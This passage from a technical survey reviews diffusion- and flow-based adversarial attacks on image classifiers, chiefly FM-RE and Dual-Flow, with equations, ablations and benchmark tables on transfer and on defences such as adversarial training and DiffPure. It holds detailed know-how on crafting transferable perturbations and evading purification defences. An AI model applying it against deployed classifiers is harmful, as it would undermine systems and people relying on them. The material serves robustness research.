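They give training time as another reason to prefer JAD, estimating that CDMA would take about 800,000 days to train on ImageNet with one graphics card. This estimate relies on the CDMA paper's figure of 100 million training epochs, which is almost certainly a mistake. If the figure counts training images instead, it amounts to 2,000 passes over CIFAR-10. The 2,000 noise levels add little training time, since each update uses one random level per image. But Li and colleagues got poor results from a short run of 100 epochs on ImageNet, so CDMA's performance on larger photographs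 remains uncertain.

### Learning from labels without pairs

Huan and colleagues (2025), in *Constraint-Aware Flow Matching via Randomized Exploration*, train a generator using the victim classifier's labels, without ready-made adversarial images or any classifier's gradients. Their method, FM-RE, mixes a clean image with a little noise, then uses a flow-matching model to turn the mixture back into an image over several steps. During training, it adds random noise to the velocity at each step and checks which label the victim gives the finished image.

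The label itself has no useful gradient, because a tiny change to the image usually leaves it the same. The probability of a wrong label over many random runs does have one:

$$\nabla_\theta\, P(\text{wrong}) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{wrong}} \sum_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(u_i \mid x_i)\Big]$$

Here $u_i$ is the randomised velocity at step $i$, $\pi_\theta$ is its Gaussian density around the network's output, and $\mathbf{1}_{\text{wrong}}$ is 1 if the victim gives a wrong label and 0 otherwise. Suppose the network's velocity for one pixel is 0.2, the randomised value is 0.5, and the run ends in a wrong label. The update then raises the network's output above 0.2. Runs that end in the correct label contribute nothing to this term. The ordinary flow-matching loss keeps the results close to real images.

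After training, FM-RE drops the random velocities and needs no further labels from the victim model. It cut a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50's accuracy from 95.3% to 28.2%, and that of LeNet-5, a small digit classifier, from 99.1% to 18.7%. Training took about 34 hours for CIFAR-10 and 12 hours for the digits.

FM-RE has no stated pixel budget and relies on starting close to the clean image to preserve the correct class. However, Huan and colleagues note that a few digits came to resemble other digits, such as a 1 that turned into a 7, so some of LeNet-5's "errors" were correct answers. They also tested each generator only on the classifier whose labels it had used in training, so their results don't show whether the attack transfers to other classifiers.

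## Dual-Flow, a diffusion generator trained through a surrogate

Dual-Flow (Chen et al., NeurIPS 2025) trains a diffusion model directly on a surrogate's loss, as feed-forward generators do. It needs only ordinary photographs for training, whereas CDMA's diffusion model learns to imitate finished adversarial images. Dual-Flow makes targeted attacks, and one set of weights covers several target classes. Once the model is trained, an attacker needs only a photograph and the name of the target class.

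### Out and back

The attack uses two versions of Stable Diffusion and has three stages:

1. The original model carries the photograph a quarter of the way to noise, in six deterministic steps with an empty text prompt.
2. A lightly retrained copy carries the result back in six steps. Its prompt is "a photo of a" followed by the name of the target class.
3. A final clip limits the change in each pixel value to 16/255.

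Written as differential equations, the two flows are

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = v_\phi(x, t, \varnothing) \;\;\text{from } t = 0 \text{ to } \tau, \qquad \frac{dx}{dt} = v_\theta(x, t, c) \;\;\text{from } t = \tau \text{ back to } 0$$

Here $v$ is the velocity function, $\phi$ stands for the original weights, $\theta$ for the retrained ones, $\varnothing$ for the empty prompt and $c$ for the target class. Chen and colleagues set $\tau$ to 0.25, so each of the six steps covers a time $\delta$ of about 0.042:

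$$x_{t+\delta} = x_t + \delta\, v_\phi(x_t, t, \varnothing), \qquad x_{t-\delta} = x_t - \delta\, v_\theta(x_t, t, c)$$

The outward flow is a partial inversion. If the return flow used the original weights and the empty prompt, it would roughly reproduce the photograph, so the attack depends on the new weights and the new prompt. A quarter of the way along Stable Diffusion's usual noise schedule, the latent still has about 80% of its amplitude, enough to preserve the photograph's layout.

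CGNC uses the same prompt, but its generator has to learn what "a photo of a barometer" looks like from scratch, using the surrogate's gradients, whereas Stable Diffusion has already learned this.

The published algorithm treats $x$ as an image throughout. Stable Diffusion works on latents, so an implementation must encode the image before the first step and decode the latent before any clipping or classification.

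### Retraining with LoRA

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheap way to retrain a large network. It freezes each chosen weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction made from two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ is 1,280 by 1,280, it contains about 1.6 million weights. Dual-Flow uses a rank of 16, so $B$ is 1,280 by 16, $A$ is 16 by 1,280, and training adjusts only 40,960 numbers, or 2.5% as many. The method relies on the idea that adapting a large network requires changes in relatively few directions.

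LoRA mainly saves memory during training. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (2026) cites a comparison on a language model with 7 billion weights, in which full retraining took about 60 GB and LoRA about 23 GB. LoRA doesn't slow the finished network, because one can add $BA$ to $W$ once and then discard $B$ and $A$.

Training starts with $\theta = \phi$, so the return flow begins as the original Stable Diffusion with a different prompt. The low rank may also help preserve what the model has learned about images, but Chen and colleagues report results only for rank 16.

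### Training on the model's own trajectory

For each training photograph, the algorithm picks a target class at random and runs the outward flow with the frozen weights. It then runs the return flow with the current retrained weights. At each of the six return steps, it computes the clean estimate, clips it to the perturbation budget, feeds it to the surrogate $f$ and updates the weights:

$$\hat{x}_0 = x_t - t\, v_\theta(x_t, t, c), \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \gamma\, \nabla_\theta L\big(f(\text{clip}(\hat{x}_0)),\, c\big)$$

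Here $\gamma$ is the learning rate and $L$ is the cross-entropy loss. The algorithm lists $f$ as the "victim model", but $f$ is the surrogate. The main training run takes 50,000 steps with a batch size of 8.

Suppose a pixel has the value 0.50 in the photograph, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the outward flow takes it to 0.40 at time 0.25. The original model's velocity there is −0.4, so its clean estimate is the original value, 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.50. If the retrained model's velocity is −0.2, its clean estimate is 0.45. The budget allows values from 0.437 to 0.563, so 0.45 goes to the surrogate unchanged, and the surrogate's gradient can adjust the retrained model's weights. The sampler then takes a short step, from 0.40 to about 0.408, and the procedure repeats from there.

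If the retrained velocity were 0.1, the clean estimate would be 0.375, and the clip would raise it to 0.437. A small change in the velocity would not change the clipped value, so this pixel would contribute nothing to the update. Chen and colleagues call this dynamic gradient clipping. Feed-forward generators often avoid hard clipping because it blocks gradients, but Dual-Flow uses it deliberately so that training rewards only changes that remain after clipping to the budget. The intermediate images can still differ from the photograph by more than the budget allows.

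Chen and colleagues also tried a squared-error loss that keeps the return flow close to the original path. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, this reduced the average attack success rate on six other networks from 70.8% to 56.1%.

The update appears to treat the current state $x_t$ as fixed, as the paper's proofs do. Each gradient then passes through the diffusion network only once, so training needs less memory than backpropagating through a whole chain of denoising steps would.

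### Why randomly noised photographs don't work

Ordinary diffusion training adds noise to photographs at random times and never runs the sampler. An attack network trained this way learns only from noisy versions of unaltered photographs. During an attack, its first return step already pushes the image towards the target class, so from the second step on it receives images unlike those it was trained on.

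A one-number image shows how this can go wrong. The photograph has the value 1, the budget is 0.5, the noise is zero for simplicity, and the surrogate assigns the target class to values between 1.2 and 1.4. A network trained only on the value 1 learns to add 0.3, which makes the clean estimate 1.3.

A six-step sampler moves a sixth of the way to the clean estimate in its first step, a fifth of the remaining way in its second, and so on until its last step covers all the distance left. The first step takes the image from 1 to 1.05. The network then adds 0.3 again, which gives a clean estimate of 1.35, although it needed to add only 0.25. These repeated additions bring the image to 1.735 after the last step. The clip reduces it to 1.5, which is still too high for the target class.

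When a network is trained on its own trajectory, its training inputs include the value 1.05, and the surrogate's loss trains it to target about 1.3 from there too. In this example, the mismatch also gets worse with more steps. The other network ends at 1.3 with one step, 1.45 with two and 1.735 with six. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in real attacks, where more sampling steps helped the models trained on their own trajectories, but success fell quickly for those trained at random times.

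The table gives targeted success rates with ResNet-152 as the surrogate.

| How training reaches the noisy state | Where the return flow trains | Sampler in the attack | Success on surrogate | Average on six other networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic outward flow | Its own trajectory | Deterministic | 92.4% | 70.8% |
| Random noise at time $\tau$ | Its own trajectory | Stochastic | 74.6% | 46.0% |
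| Random noise at time $\tau$ | Its own trajectory | Deterministic | 68.6% | 40.1% |
| Random noise at a random time | Noised photographs | Deterministic | 55.4% | 33.0% |
| Random noise at a random time | Noised photographs | Stochastic | 29.2% | 14.9% |

The gap between 70.8% and 33.0% has two causes. Training on the model's own trajectory, still starting from random noise, raised transfer by 7 percentage points with the deterministic sampler and 31 with the stochastic one. Replacing the random noise with the deterministic outward flow added another 25 to 31 points, so the outward flow matters at least as much as the trajectory training.

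Chen and colleagues argue that randomness makes it harder for one step to build on another, and that errors accumulate when the steps are large. Another likely reason is that random noise hides fine detail, which the return flow must generate again. Much of this generated detail will differ from the photograph by more than the budget, so clipping will reduce the difference. The deterministic flow keeps more of the information needed to reproduce the photograph.

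### What the two propositions prove

Chen and colleagues give two mathematical results in support of the method. One is about the existence of a suitable flow. Let $j(x)$ be the surrogate's log probability of the target class, which is the negative of the cross-entropy loss. Within the set of permitted images, they construct a flow along which $j$ never falls:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \eta(x)\,\mu(x)^m\,\nabla j(x)$$

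The flow is essentially gradient ascent on $j$ that slows down near the edge of the set. The factor $\mu(x)^m$ shrinks to zero at the edge, so the image can't leave the set. The factor $\eta$ lies between 0 and 1 and stops the motion near points where the gradient vanishes. Along the flow, $j$ changes at the rate $\eta\,\mu^m\,\|\nabla j\|^2$, so it never decreases.

The proof assumes that the permitted set has a smooth boundary and that $j$ is a smooth function whose flat points are isolated. Neither assumption holds exactly, because a pixel budget defines a high-dimensional cube, which has edges and corners, and classifiers such as ResNet-152 contain units whose output has a kink at zero. Rounding the cube's corners and slightly smoothing the classifier would probably fix both problems.

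The main text's claim that $j$ rises strictly almost everywhere is also slightly wrong, because $\eta$ stops the flow in a neighbourhood of every flat point. Leaving out $\eta$ would fix the argument, since the gradient already vanishes at the flat points.

A more serious limitation is that the result establishes only that such a flow exists. It doesn't show that a network with rank-16 corrections can represent the flow, that training will find it, or that the rise in $j$ is enough to change a label. A flow that raised the target's probability from 0.001 to 0.002 on every image would satisfy the proposition.

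The other proposition is that, during training, updating the weights at time $t$ doesn't increase the loss of the clean estimate at the next step, $t - \delta$, provided $\delta$ is small enough and all the functions are smooth. The reasoning is that neighbouring states are nearly the same, so their gradients with respect to the weights are nearly the same too. Suppose the network has one weight, the gradient at $t$ is 2.0 and the gradient at $t - \delta$ is 1.9. With a learning rate of 0.01, the update lowers the weight by 0.02, which lowers the loss at $t - \delta$ by about 1.9 × 0.02 = 0.038.

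If the gradient at $t - \delta$ were −0.1 instead, the same update would raise the loss by 0.002. A small enough $\delta$ rules this out in theory, but with only six steps, $\delta$ may be too large in practice. The result also covers only one update on one image with one target class, and a later update on another image could undo the improvement.

The proposition also does not explain why the deterministic version beats the stochastic one. The random noise in one step of a stochastic sampler shrinks to zero as $\delta$ does, so neighbouring states also become close and much the same argument applies. The difference in the ablation arises with large steps, where the proposition gives no guarantee for either version.

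Neither result applies to transfer, because the surrogate is the only classifier in the proofs. In the earlier example, classifier A mislabels values below 0.8 and classifier B mislabels values above 1.2. If A is the surrogate, a flow can lower the image from 1 to 0.7 with steadily falling loss, as the propositions require, but lowering the image will never fool B. Evidence that Dual-Flow's attacks transfer therefore has to come from experiments.

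### Targeted success on other networks

Chen and colleagues trained one model with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and another with ResNet-152. They attacked 1,000 photographs from a 2017 NeurIPS competition with the usual perturbation budget and averaged the results over eight target classes. *LoRA Weights for Dual-Flow*, a page on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, lists the eight classes by number, and they include sea lion, barometer and fig.

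| Surrogate | Attack | Success on surrogate | Average on six other standard networks | Average on six "robust" networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | C-GSP | 93.4% | 51.1% | 24.3% |
| Inception-v3 | CGNC | 96.0% | 52.8% | 28.6% |
| Inception-v3 | Dual-Flow | 90.1% | 74.0% | 62.3% |
| ResNet-152 | C-GSP | 93.2% | 47.0% | 36.0% |
| ResNet-152 | CGNC | 95.9% | 58.4% | 51.1% |
| ResNet-152 | Dual-Flow | 92.4% | 70.8% | 66.9% |

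Dual-Flow does slightly worse than the earlier generators on its surrogate but much better on other networks. Its low-rank corrections and pretrained knowledge may make it rely less on the surrogate's peculiarities.

Dual-Flow's lead over CGNC varies a lot. The paper's abstract highlights transfer from Inception-v3 to ResNet-152, where Dual-Flow succeeds 77.1% of the time and CGNC 42.5%, the largest gap on any standard network. From ResNet-152 to DenseNet-121, the two attacks are tied at 85.7%. A larger test on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images gave almost the same averages as the main test, with 73.0% for Dual-Flow and 54.1% for CGNC from Inception-v3, so the lead doesn't come from the choice of 1,000 photographs in the main test.

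Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned the shared model separately for each target class, using 10,000 more training steps. During fine-tuning, they blanked random patches of the perturbation, as in CGNC's single-target version.

With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, specialising raised CGNC's average transfer from 52.8% to 70.0%, but Dual-Flow's only from 74.0% to 76.8%. With ResNet-152, CGNC rose from 58.4% to 68.8%. The paper prints an average of 76.12% for the specialised Dual-Flow, but its six entries average 73.20%, so specialising gained 2.4 percentage points, not the 5.4 implied by the printed average.

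These results suggest that much of Dual-Flow's advantage comes from handling several classes with one set of weights. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, its lead over CGNC is 21 percentage points when the classes share a model and 7 when each class has its own. This fits Chen and colleagues' view that earlier multi-target generators lacked capacity. But Dual-Flow differs from CGNC in both size and pretraining, and the experiments don't separate their effects. They also cover only eight of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and C-GSP's success fell sharply when it had to cover all 1,000.

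### How the "robust" models learned

The paper's most striking defence result is the increase from 28.6% to 62.3% on robust models, although the six entries average 62.8%. The "robust" models were trained in several ways, four of the six without adversarial images. The table shows success rates with Inception-v3 as the surrogate.

| Network | Training | CGNC | Dual-Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | Adversarial images | 24.4% | 54.5% |
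| Inception-ResNet-v2 | Adversarial images made with several networks | 22.5% | 55.6% |
| ResNet-50 | Stylised photographs | 8.9% | 45.9% |
| ResNet-50 | Stylised and ordinary photographs | 40.8% | 74.6% |
| ResNet-50 | Fine-tuning on an auxiliary dataset | 52.2% | 78.5% |
| ResNet-50 | AugMix, which blends distorted copies of each photograph | 22.9% | 67.6% |

A stylised photograph keeps the shapes of the original but has the textures of a painting. A network trained on such images has to rely more on shape. AugMix prepares a network for ordinary image distortions. Neither method is a defence against an attacker.

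Even the two networks trained on adversarial images seem to be weak defences, since CGNC also fools them more than 20% of the time. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, which doesn't include Dual-Flow, none of the three targeted generators had a success rate above 0.2% on an adversarially trained network, although the best, M3D, averaged 61.9% on the seven standard networks other than ResNet-50. Dual-Flow's results are therefore little evidence of how well it would work against a strongly trained classifier.

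Dual-Flow's attacks succeeded five times as often as CGNC's on the ResNet-50 trained only on stylised photographs. Fine, repetitive texture should have little effect on this network, so Dual-Flow's perturbations presumably contain recognisable shapes.

### Target-class features in the perturbation

The pictures in the Dual-Flow paper are consistent with this. Before the final clip, the altered image keeps the photograph's layout and colours but resembles the target class. CGNC's perturbations contain small, repeated fragments of the target, while Dual-Flow's contain more complete objects.

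Chen and colleagues tested this by feeding the stretched perturbations to the classifiers without the photographs, as Yang and colleagues had done for C-GSP. The table shows how often each network predicted the target class when Inception-v3 was the surrogate. It also includes the rates for Dual-Flow's complete images before clipping.

| Network | CGNC's perturbation alone | Dual-Flow's perturbation alone | Dual-Flow's unclipped image |
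|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 (surrogate) | 56.8% | 86.6% | 99.1% |
| Inception-v4 | 19.2% | 81.2% | 95.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 10.6% | 74.6% | 97.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 13.1% | 70.7% | 96.8% |
| VGG-16 | 3.4% | 55.1% | 88.0% |

CGNC's patterns are much more effective on the surrogate than on the other networks, whereas Dual-Flow's work on all of them. Chen and colleagues conclude that Dual-Flow transfers because it adds features of the target class and depends less on one network's decision boundary.

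Much of the target survives in such a small perturbation because the clip preserves the direction of every change and shrinks only the large ones. Suppose three pixels have the value 100 in the photograph, and the return flow changes them to 180, 106 and 20. With a budget of 16 levels, the clip turns these into 116, 106 and 84. The perturbation is then a low-contrast version of the difference between the photograph and a picture of the target class, and stretching it restores much of the contrast.

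Tests with blurred images give further evidence that the pattern is coarse. Blurring the input to DenseNet-121 with a Gaussian filter lowered Dual-Flow's success rate from 82.6% to 53.0% and CGNC's from 63.0% to 28.3%, so Dual-Flow kept about 64% of its original rate and CGNC about 45%.

Other work only partly supports the explanation. Liu and colleagues, whose generator TGAF also draws on Stable Diffusion, compared each perturbation's features with the average features of real images of the target class. The similarity was 0.67 for TGAF and slightly lower for two earlier generators, which also transferred less well. In an ablation in their preprint, replacing the latents from Stable Diffusion with CLIP's encodings of the class names lowered average transfer to six convolutional networks from 68.9% to 62.7% with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, and from 64.3% to 59.9% with ResNet-152. So a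 diffusion model's knowledge of the target helps, but on its own it adds only about 4 to 6 points, compared with Dual-Flow's 21-point lead over CGNC.

Giving a generator information about the target evidently doesn't guarantee an effective perturbation. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, AIM receives an image of the target concept as a guide, yet it had the lowest average success rate of the three generators, 23.2% compared with 46.8% for M3D.

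*Latent Transfer Attack* likewise concludes from DiffAttack's weak results that strong transfer depends on the optimisation as well as the generative model's knowledge. Dual-Flow's ablation is consistent with this, since the same Stable Diffusion model gave results from 14.9% to 70.8% depending on the training and sampling.

The experiments lack a test without surrogate training. Such a test could run the photograph through the forward and reverse flows using Stable Diffusion's original weights, with the target's name as the prompt, and then clip the result. If the clipped images fooled a large share of networks, much of Dual-Flow's transfer would come from ordinary image editing. If they mostly failed, the surrogate's gradients would be responsible for making the target's features prominent enough to survive clipping.

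### Is a faint barometer still adversarial?

Dual-Flow's unclipped images don't clearly qualify as adversarial examples. If one of them looks like a barometer, the label "barometer" is right.

The clipped images probably qualify, because no pixel value changes by more than 16 levels and a dog in the photograph should still look like a dog. But Chen and colleagues didn't ask people to label the images, and they write that the clipped ones visibly keep "substantial semantic features of the target class". Some viewers might see a dog with a faint barometer printed over it.

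The classifier gives far too much weight to the faint barometer pattern, and an attacker can exploit this error. The barometer is arguably present in the image, and ImageNet classifiers must choose one label even though many ordinary photographs contain two objects. But the dog has full contrast and the barometer has very little, so no sensible viewer would name the barometer first.

When a perturbation contains features of its target, such as a faint barometer, high transfer between networks is less surprising and is weaker evidence of shared blind spots. Networks that respond to the barometer have learned what barometers look like, as they were trained to do, whereas networks that respond to the same meaningless noise must share some hidden quirk of training. The remedy may also differ, because a defence that removes fine noise will leave a coarse drawing mostly intact, while training on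 photographs with faint overlays might teach a network to ignore them.

How adversarial the attack is therefore depends on contrast. A human study could measure this by asking participants to name the main object and say whether they can also see the target. A real photograph of the target, clipped to within 16 levels of the original image, would be a useful comparison. If that overlay fooled classifiers nearly as often as Dual-Flow did, the attack would work mostly because classifiers are sensitive to faint objects.

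### Later work

Independent tests of Dual-Flow are scarce. Liu and colleagues provide the closest comparison, testing TGAF on the same photographs and target classes but not including Dual-Flow. Their results for CGNC match those in the Dual-Flow paper to within 0.1 percentage points on every shared network, so the two papers' figures should be comparable.

With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, Dual-Flow averages 74.0% on the six other standard networks and 62.8% on the six robust ones, compared with 68.9% and 45.5% for TGAF. TGAF does better on a few networks, including VGG-16 (70.6% to Dual-Flow's 67.1%), and on the surrogate itself, where it reaches 98.2%.

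Liu and colleagues also attacked transformers, where TGAF's success rate fell to 33.0% on ViT-B and 42.6% on Swin-T. All of Dual-Flow's reported victim models are convolutional networks, so how well it transfers to transformers is unknown.

Research on velocity functions has returned to attacking one image at a time. *AdvFM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues) perturbs the clean estimate at each noisy state and converts this perturbation into a change in the velocity. According to the supplement (2026), each update combines the classifier's gradient at the current clean estimate with its gradient at the estimate a short step ahead. The attack therefore computes new changes to the flow for each image, whereas Dual-Flow learns its changes in training and then keeps them fixed.

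## How the two kinds compare on transfer, defences and cost

Researchers who propose new attacks usually choose their own target models and baselines, so their results can't establish which kind of attack transfers better. The best common test is the benchmark that Wang and colleagues published in February 2026, which covers about a hundred transfer attacks.

### Untargeted attacks

Wang and colleagues perturbed 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a budget of 16/255, using ResNet-50 as the default surrogate. They tested the images on five defences and eight ordinary classifiers, of which four were vision transformers and four were convolutional networks, including ResNet-50 itself.

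The headline average covers all 13 victims, including the surrogate, ResNet-50. An attack that always fooled ResNet-50 and never fooled any other victim would average 7.7%, so the table separates the groups. The benchmark lists CDA as "CDTP".

| Attack | Kind | Seven ordinary networks besides ResNet-50 | Five defences | All 13 victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPS | Per image | 96.5% | 82.0% | 91.2% |
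| DRA | Per image, retrained surrogate | 88.2% | 82.3% | 86.4% |
| MEF | Per image | 86.7% | 60.3% | 77.5% |
| LTP | Trained generator | 87.5% | 52.7% | 75.1% |
| CDA | Trained generator | 76.7% | 54.3% | 69.6% |
| GRA | Per image | 71.7% | 56.6% | 67.9% |
| DiffAttack | Per image, through a diffusion model | 45.2% | 43.6% | 48.2% |
| FGSM with steps and momentum | Per image | 34.3% | 31.5% | 38.3% |

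Trained generators transfer well. Only five of the other attacks have a higher average than LTP, and on ordinary networks LTP is about level with DRA and MEF. But whether an attack is instance-agnostic is a poor guide to how well it transfers, because results vary much more within each kind than between the two. Per-image attacks range from below 30% to 91.2%, and trained generators from 44.1% to 75.1%.

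The best per-image attacks probably benefit from averaging without training on many photographs. OPS works on a single photograph but applies many transformations and random perturbations while computing the gradient. It does especially well on ViT, the network least like the surrogate, where it reaches 90.6% compared with LTP's 53.5%.

DRA also has a training stage, which fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients resemble the score function for images of the correct class. DRA then attacks each image separately. An attacker could train a generator through the same fine-tuned surrogate, so part of DRA's lead over LTP may come from the surrogate. Wang and colleagues warn against comparing attacks across their categories because many of the techniques can be combined.

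The generator results are also open to some doubt, because three of the trained generators may have been trained on networks other than ResNet-50. ADA, GE-AdvGAN and DSVA fooled VGG-16 about 90% of the time but ResNet-50 only about 70%, and an attack rarely does so much worse on its own surrogate than on another network. LTP and CDA don't show this pattern clearly.

Wang and colleagues classify DiffAttack as a generation-based attack, but it optimises a latent for every image, so its 48.2% is not evidence against trained generators. That figure also does not represent all diffusion attacks, since APA, also using ResNet-50 as the surrogate, reached 88.0% on nine other classifiers in its developers' tests. Compared with the ordinary momentum attack, DiffAttack does slightly worse on VGG-16 but much better on the transformers, such as Swin (47.1% compared with 28.1%). This fits the earlier finding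 that a diffusion model helps most on networks unlike the surrogate.

### Targeted attacks and weak baselines

In the Dual-Flow paper, Chen and colleagues say that instance-agnostic attacks generally transfer better, and their results seem to support this strongly. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, Dual-Flow had an average success rate of 70.8% on other networks. The eight per-image attacks they tested averaged between 0.3% and 12.8%, with the highest rate from SU, published in 2023.

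The benchmark shows how weak those baselines were.

| Targeted attack | Kind | Seven ordinary networks besides ResNet-50 | All 13 victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2T | Per image | 77.6% | 56.6% |
| M3D | Trained generator | 61.9% | 46.8% |
| Everywhere | Per image | 54.0% | 41.3% |
| CFM | Per image | 47.6% | 37.7% |
| TTP | Trained generator | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| AIM | Trained generator | 28.7% | 23.2% |
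| SU | Per image | 5.4% | 10.8% |

Most of SU's 10.8% comes from its perfect score on the surrogate. L2T, which searches for the most useful combination of image transformations at each step, does about 14 times as well as SU on the other networks. CFM appeared in 2023 and L2T in 2024, so stronger baselines existed before the Dual-Flow paper came out in 2025.

The table omits OPS because its targeted results look wrong. Its reported success rate is 45.2% on an adversarially trained network, where no other attack exceeds 0.3%, but only 19.7% on undefended VGG-16. The success rates for the defences may include images given any wrong label, not just the target label.

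There is no direct comparison of Dual-Flow and L2T, but both were tested against VGG-16 and Inception-v3. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, Dual-Flow fooled VGG-16 on 67.6% of images and Inception-v3 on 69.6%. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, L2T fooled them on 80.5% and 79.4%. The surrogates and target classes differ, so these results don't prove that L2T is better, but they do mean that Dual-Flow's more than fivefold lead over SU doesn't show how it compares with good per-image attacks.

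Generators still beat some strong per-image attacks. M3D beats Everywhere in the benchmark, and TGAF beat Everywhere in tests by TGAF's developers. With LTP's loss, a trained generator transferred twice as well as PGD, which also suggests that training over many images helps. The evidence supports a narrower claim than the Dual-Flow paper makes: generators transfer much better than simple per-image attacks, but the best per-image attacks have caught up or moved ahead.

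### Pixel budgets and image quality

These comparisons are valid only between attacks with the same limit on the perturbation. Many diffusion attacks have no limit on pixel changes, and papers on them report FID or LPIPS to show that the images still look natural.

The two approaches count different changes as small. Nobody will notice if a photograph of a zebra is shifted one pixel to the left, but some values at the edges of the stripes may change by 200 levels. A pattern of plus and minus 16 levels across a clear sky stays within the usual limit but may be easy to see. In the DiffAttack paper, Chen and colleagues criticise pixel attacks because their perturbations can be conspicuous even when the largest change is small.

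Suppose one attack succeeds on 70% of images while changing no pixel by more than 16/255, and another succeeds on 88% with an FID of 60. There is no fixed rule for how much extra distortion the additional 18 percentage points of success would justify. Measuring both attacks by the largest pixel change would penalise the second, which wasn't designed to limit it, and measuring both by FID would penalise the first. FID also compares whole sets of images, so it can't show whether a particular successful image looks altered.

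Clipping every image to the same budget gives all attacks a common limit, but it removes changes that an unrestricted attack relies on. Dual-Flow can tolerate clipping because it is trained with it. DiffAttack's place in the benchmark is uncertain because Wang and colleagues weakened it if they clipped its images to 16/255, and otherwise allowed it larger changes than the other attacks.

For a fairer comparison, researchers could show people each altered image beside its original and ask whether they can see a difference and what the main object is. They could then compare success rates where the changes are equally visible, counting only images in which people still recognise the original class.

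### Adversarially trained classifiers

The main way to make a classifier resist attacks is adversarial training, which trains it on adversarial examples with their correct labels. A per-image attack, usually PGD, makes new examples against the current weights $w$ as training proceeds:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|r\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L\big(f_w(x+r), y\big)\Big]$$

The benchmark includes one such network and four other defences. HGD and NRP are networks trained to clean images before classification. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the majority vote. DiffPure cleans images with a diffusion model. The table lists each defence's year and the success rates of untargeted attacks against it.

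| Attack | Adversarial training (2020) | HGD (2018) | Randomised smoothing (2019) | NRP (2020) | DiffPure (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM with steps | 39.7% | 5.9% | 26.2% | 42.3% | 8.7% |
| LTP | 41.1% | 97.3% | 29.4% | 69.8% | 26.0% |
| CDA | 42.1% | 94.8% | 31.3% | 70.8% | 32.5% |
| DiffAttack | 45.7% | 39.0% | 39.7% | 59.2% | 34.3% |
| GRA | 49.7% | 73.6% | 43.1% | 75.4% | 41.3% |
| DRA | 70.8% | 93.2% | 85.7% | 86.4% | 75.3% |
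| OPS | 60.9% | 98.1% | 69.4% | 92.5% | 88.9% |

The first column overstates how well the attacks work, because its success rate counts every wrong label, including those the network would give without an attack. FGSM with steps barely transfers to anything, yet it scores 39.7% on the adversarially trained network, so this network probably mislabels nearly 40% of the photographs without any attack. LTP's 41.1% would then be almost entirely ordinary error. This problem hardly affects the targeted results, where L2T and M3D each reach 0.2%, so the network does resist both kinds of attack.

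*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) avoids the problem by counting only labels that the attack changes. It tested 13 transfer and query attacks on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255. The success rate of LGV, one of the strongest transfer attacks tested, fell from 87.39% on an ordinary network to 2.17% on an adversarially trained one from 2020. LGV scores 44.6% on such a network in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, but the budget there is four times as large, and the score is only about five points higher than that of iterative FGSM.

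Djilani and colleagues criticise research on transfer for using large budgets, small networks and victim models that were not designed to resist attacks. The criticism also applies to most of the diffusion attacks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, uses a budget of 4/255 for ImageNet. It ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of white-box and query attacks, and had tested more than 120 models (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, *RobustBench*, 2020).

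Adversarially trained networks have improved since the 2020 network in the benchmark. *Adversarial Examples are Misaligned in Diffusion Model Manifolds* (Lorenz, Durall and Keuper, 2024) lists a Swin-L transformer that labels 78.9% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly, and 59.6% under AutoAttack at 4/255. A ConvNeXt-L, a convolutional network, gets 78.0% and 58.5%. An attack's success on the 2020 network, or on the "robust" networks in the Dual-Flow tests, is weak evidence of how well it would work on these two.

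Robust networks can also help the attacker when used as surrogates. Djilani and colleagues found that they raised success on robust victims by an average of 6.49 percentage points. For BASES, which combines several surrogates with queries to the victim, success on the most robust models rose from 1.26% to 12.55%. Robust surrogates can be used beyond per-image attacks, and a generator trained through one might gain as much, but Chen and colleagues trained Dual-Flow only through ordinary surrogates.

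### Purification, smoothing and compression

Purification, which adds noise to an image and then denoises it, can protect an existing classifier without retraining it. The defender must add enough noise to hide the perturbation without losing the picture. In *Threat Model-Agnostic Adversarial Defense using Diffusion Models*, Blau, Kawar and colleagues (2022) start denoising CIFAR-10 images at step 140 of 1,000 and move ten steps at a time.

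With the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, the noise at step 140 has a standard deviation of about 61 levels out of 255, relative to the image. This is enough to hide a 16-level change to one pixel. But if the perturbation raises every pixel in a block of 100 by 16 levels, the change stands out, because the noise in the block's average is only about 6 levels. Purification should therefore work better against fine noise than against coarse patterns.

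The benchmark fits this reasoning. TIM, a per-image attack, smooths the gradient with a Gaussian filter before each step. Its overall average nearly matches the plain momentum attack's, but it succeeds 32.3% of the time against DiffPure, while the momentum attack succeeds 13.3% of the time. DiffAttack also loses relatively little, falling from 45.2% on ordinary networks to 34.3% behind DiffPure, whereas LTP falls from 87.5% to 26.0%. Chen and colleagues expected DiffAttack to resist purification because its images have already passed through a denoiser. But OPS reaches 88.9% without a diffusion model, so an attack doesn't need a denoiser to resist purification.

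Tests of Dual-Flow on blurred images suggest that coarse patterns also survive ordinary smoothing better than fine ones. Dual-Flow beat CGNC under JPEG compression as well. TIM suggests that a per-image attack can get a similar benefit by smoothing its gradients.

None of these results measures DiffPure against an attacker who knows about it. An adaptive attack differentiates through the defence as well as the classifier. If the purifier $g$ is hard to differentiate, the attacker can take the gradient at the purified image instead, as one version of Diff-PGD does. This shortcut is known as BPDA:

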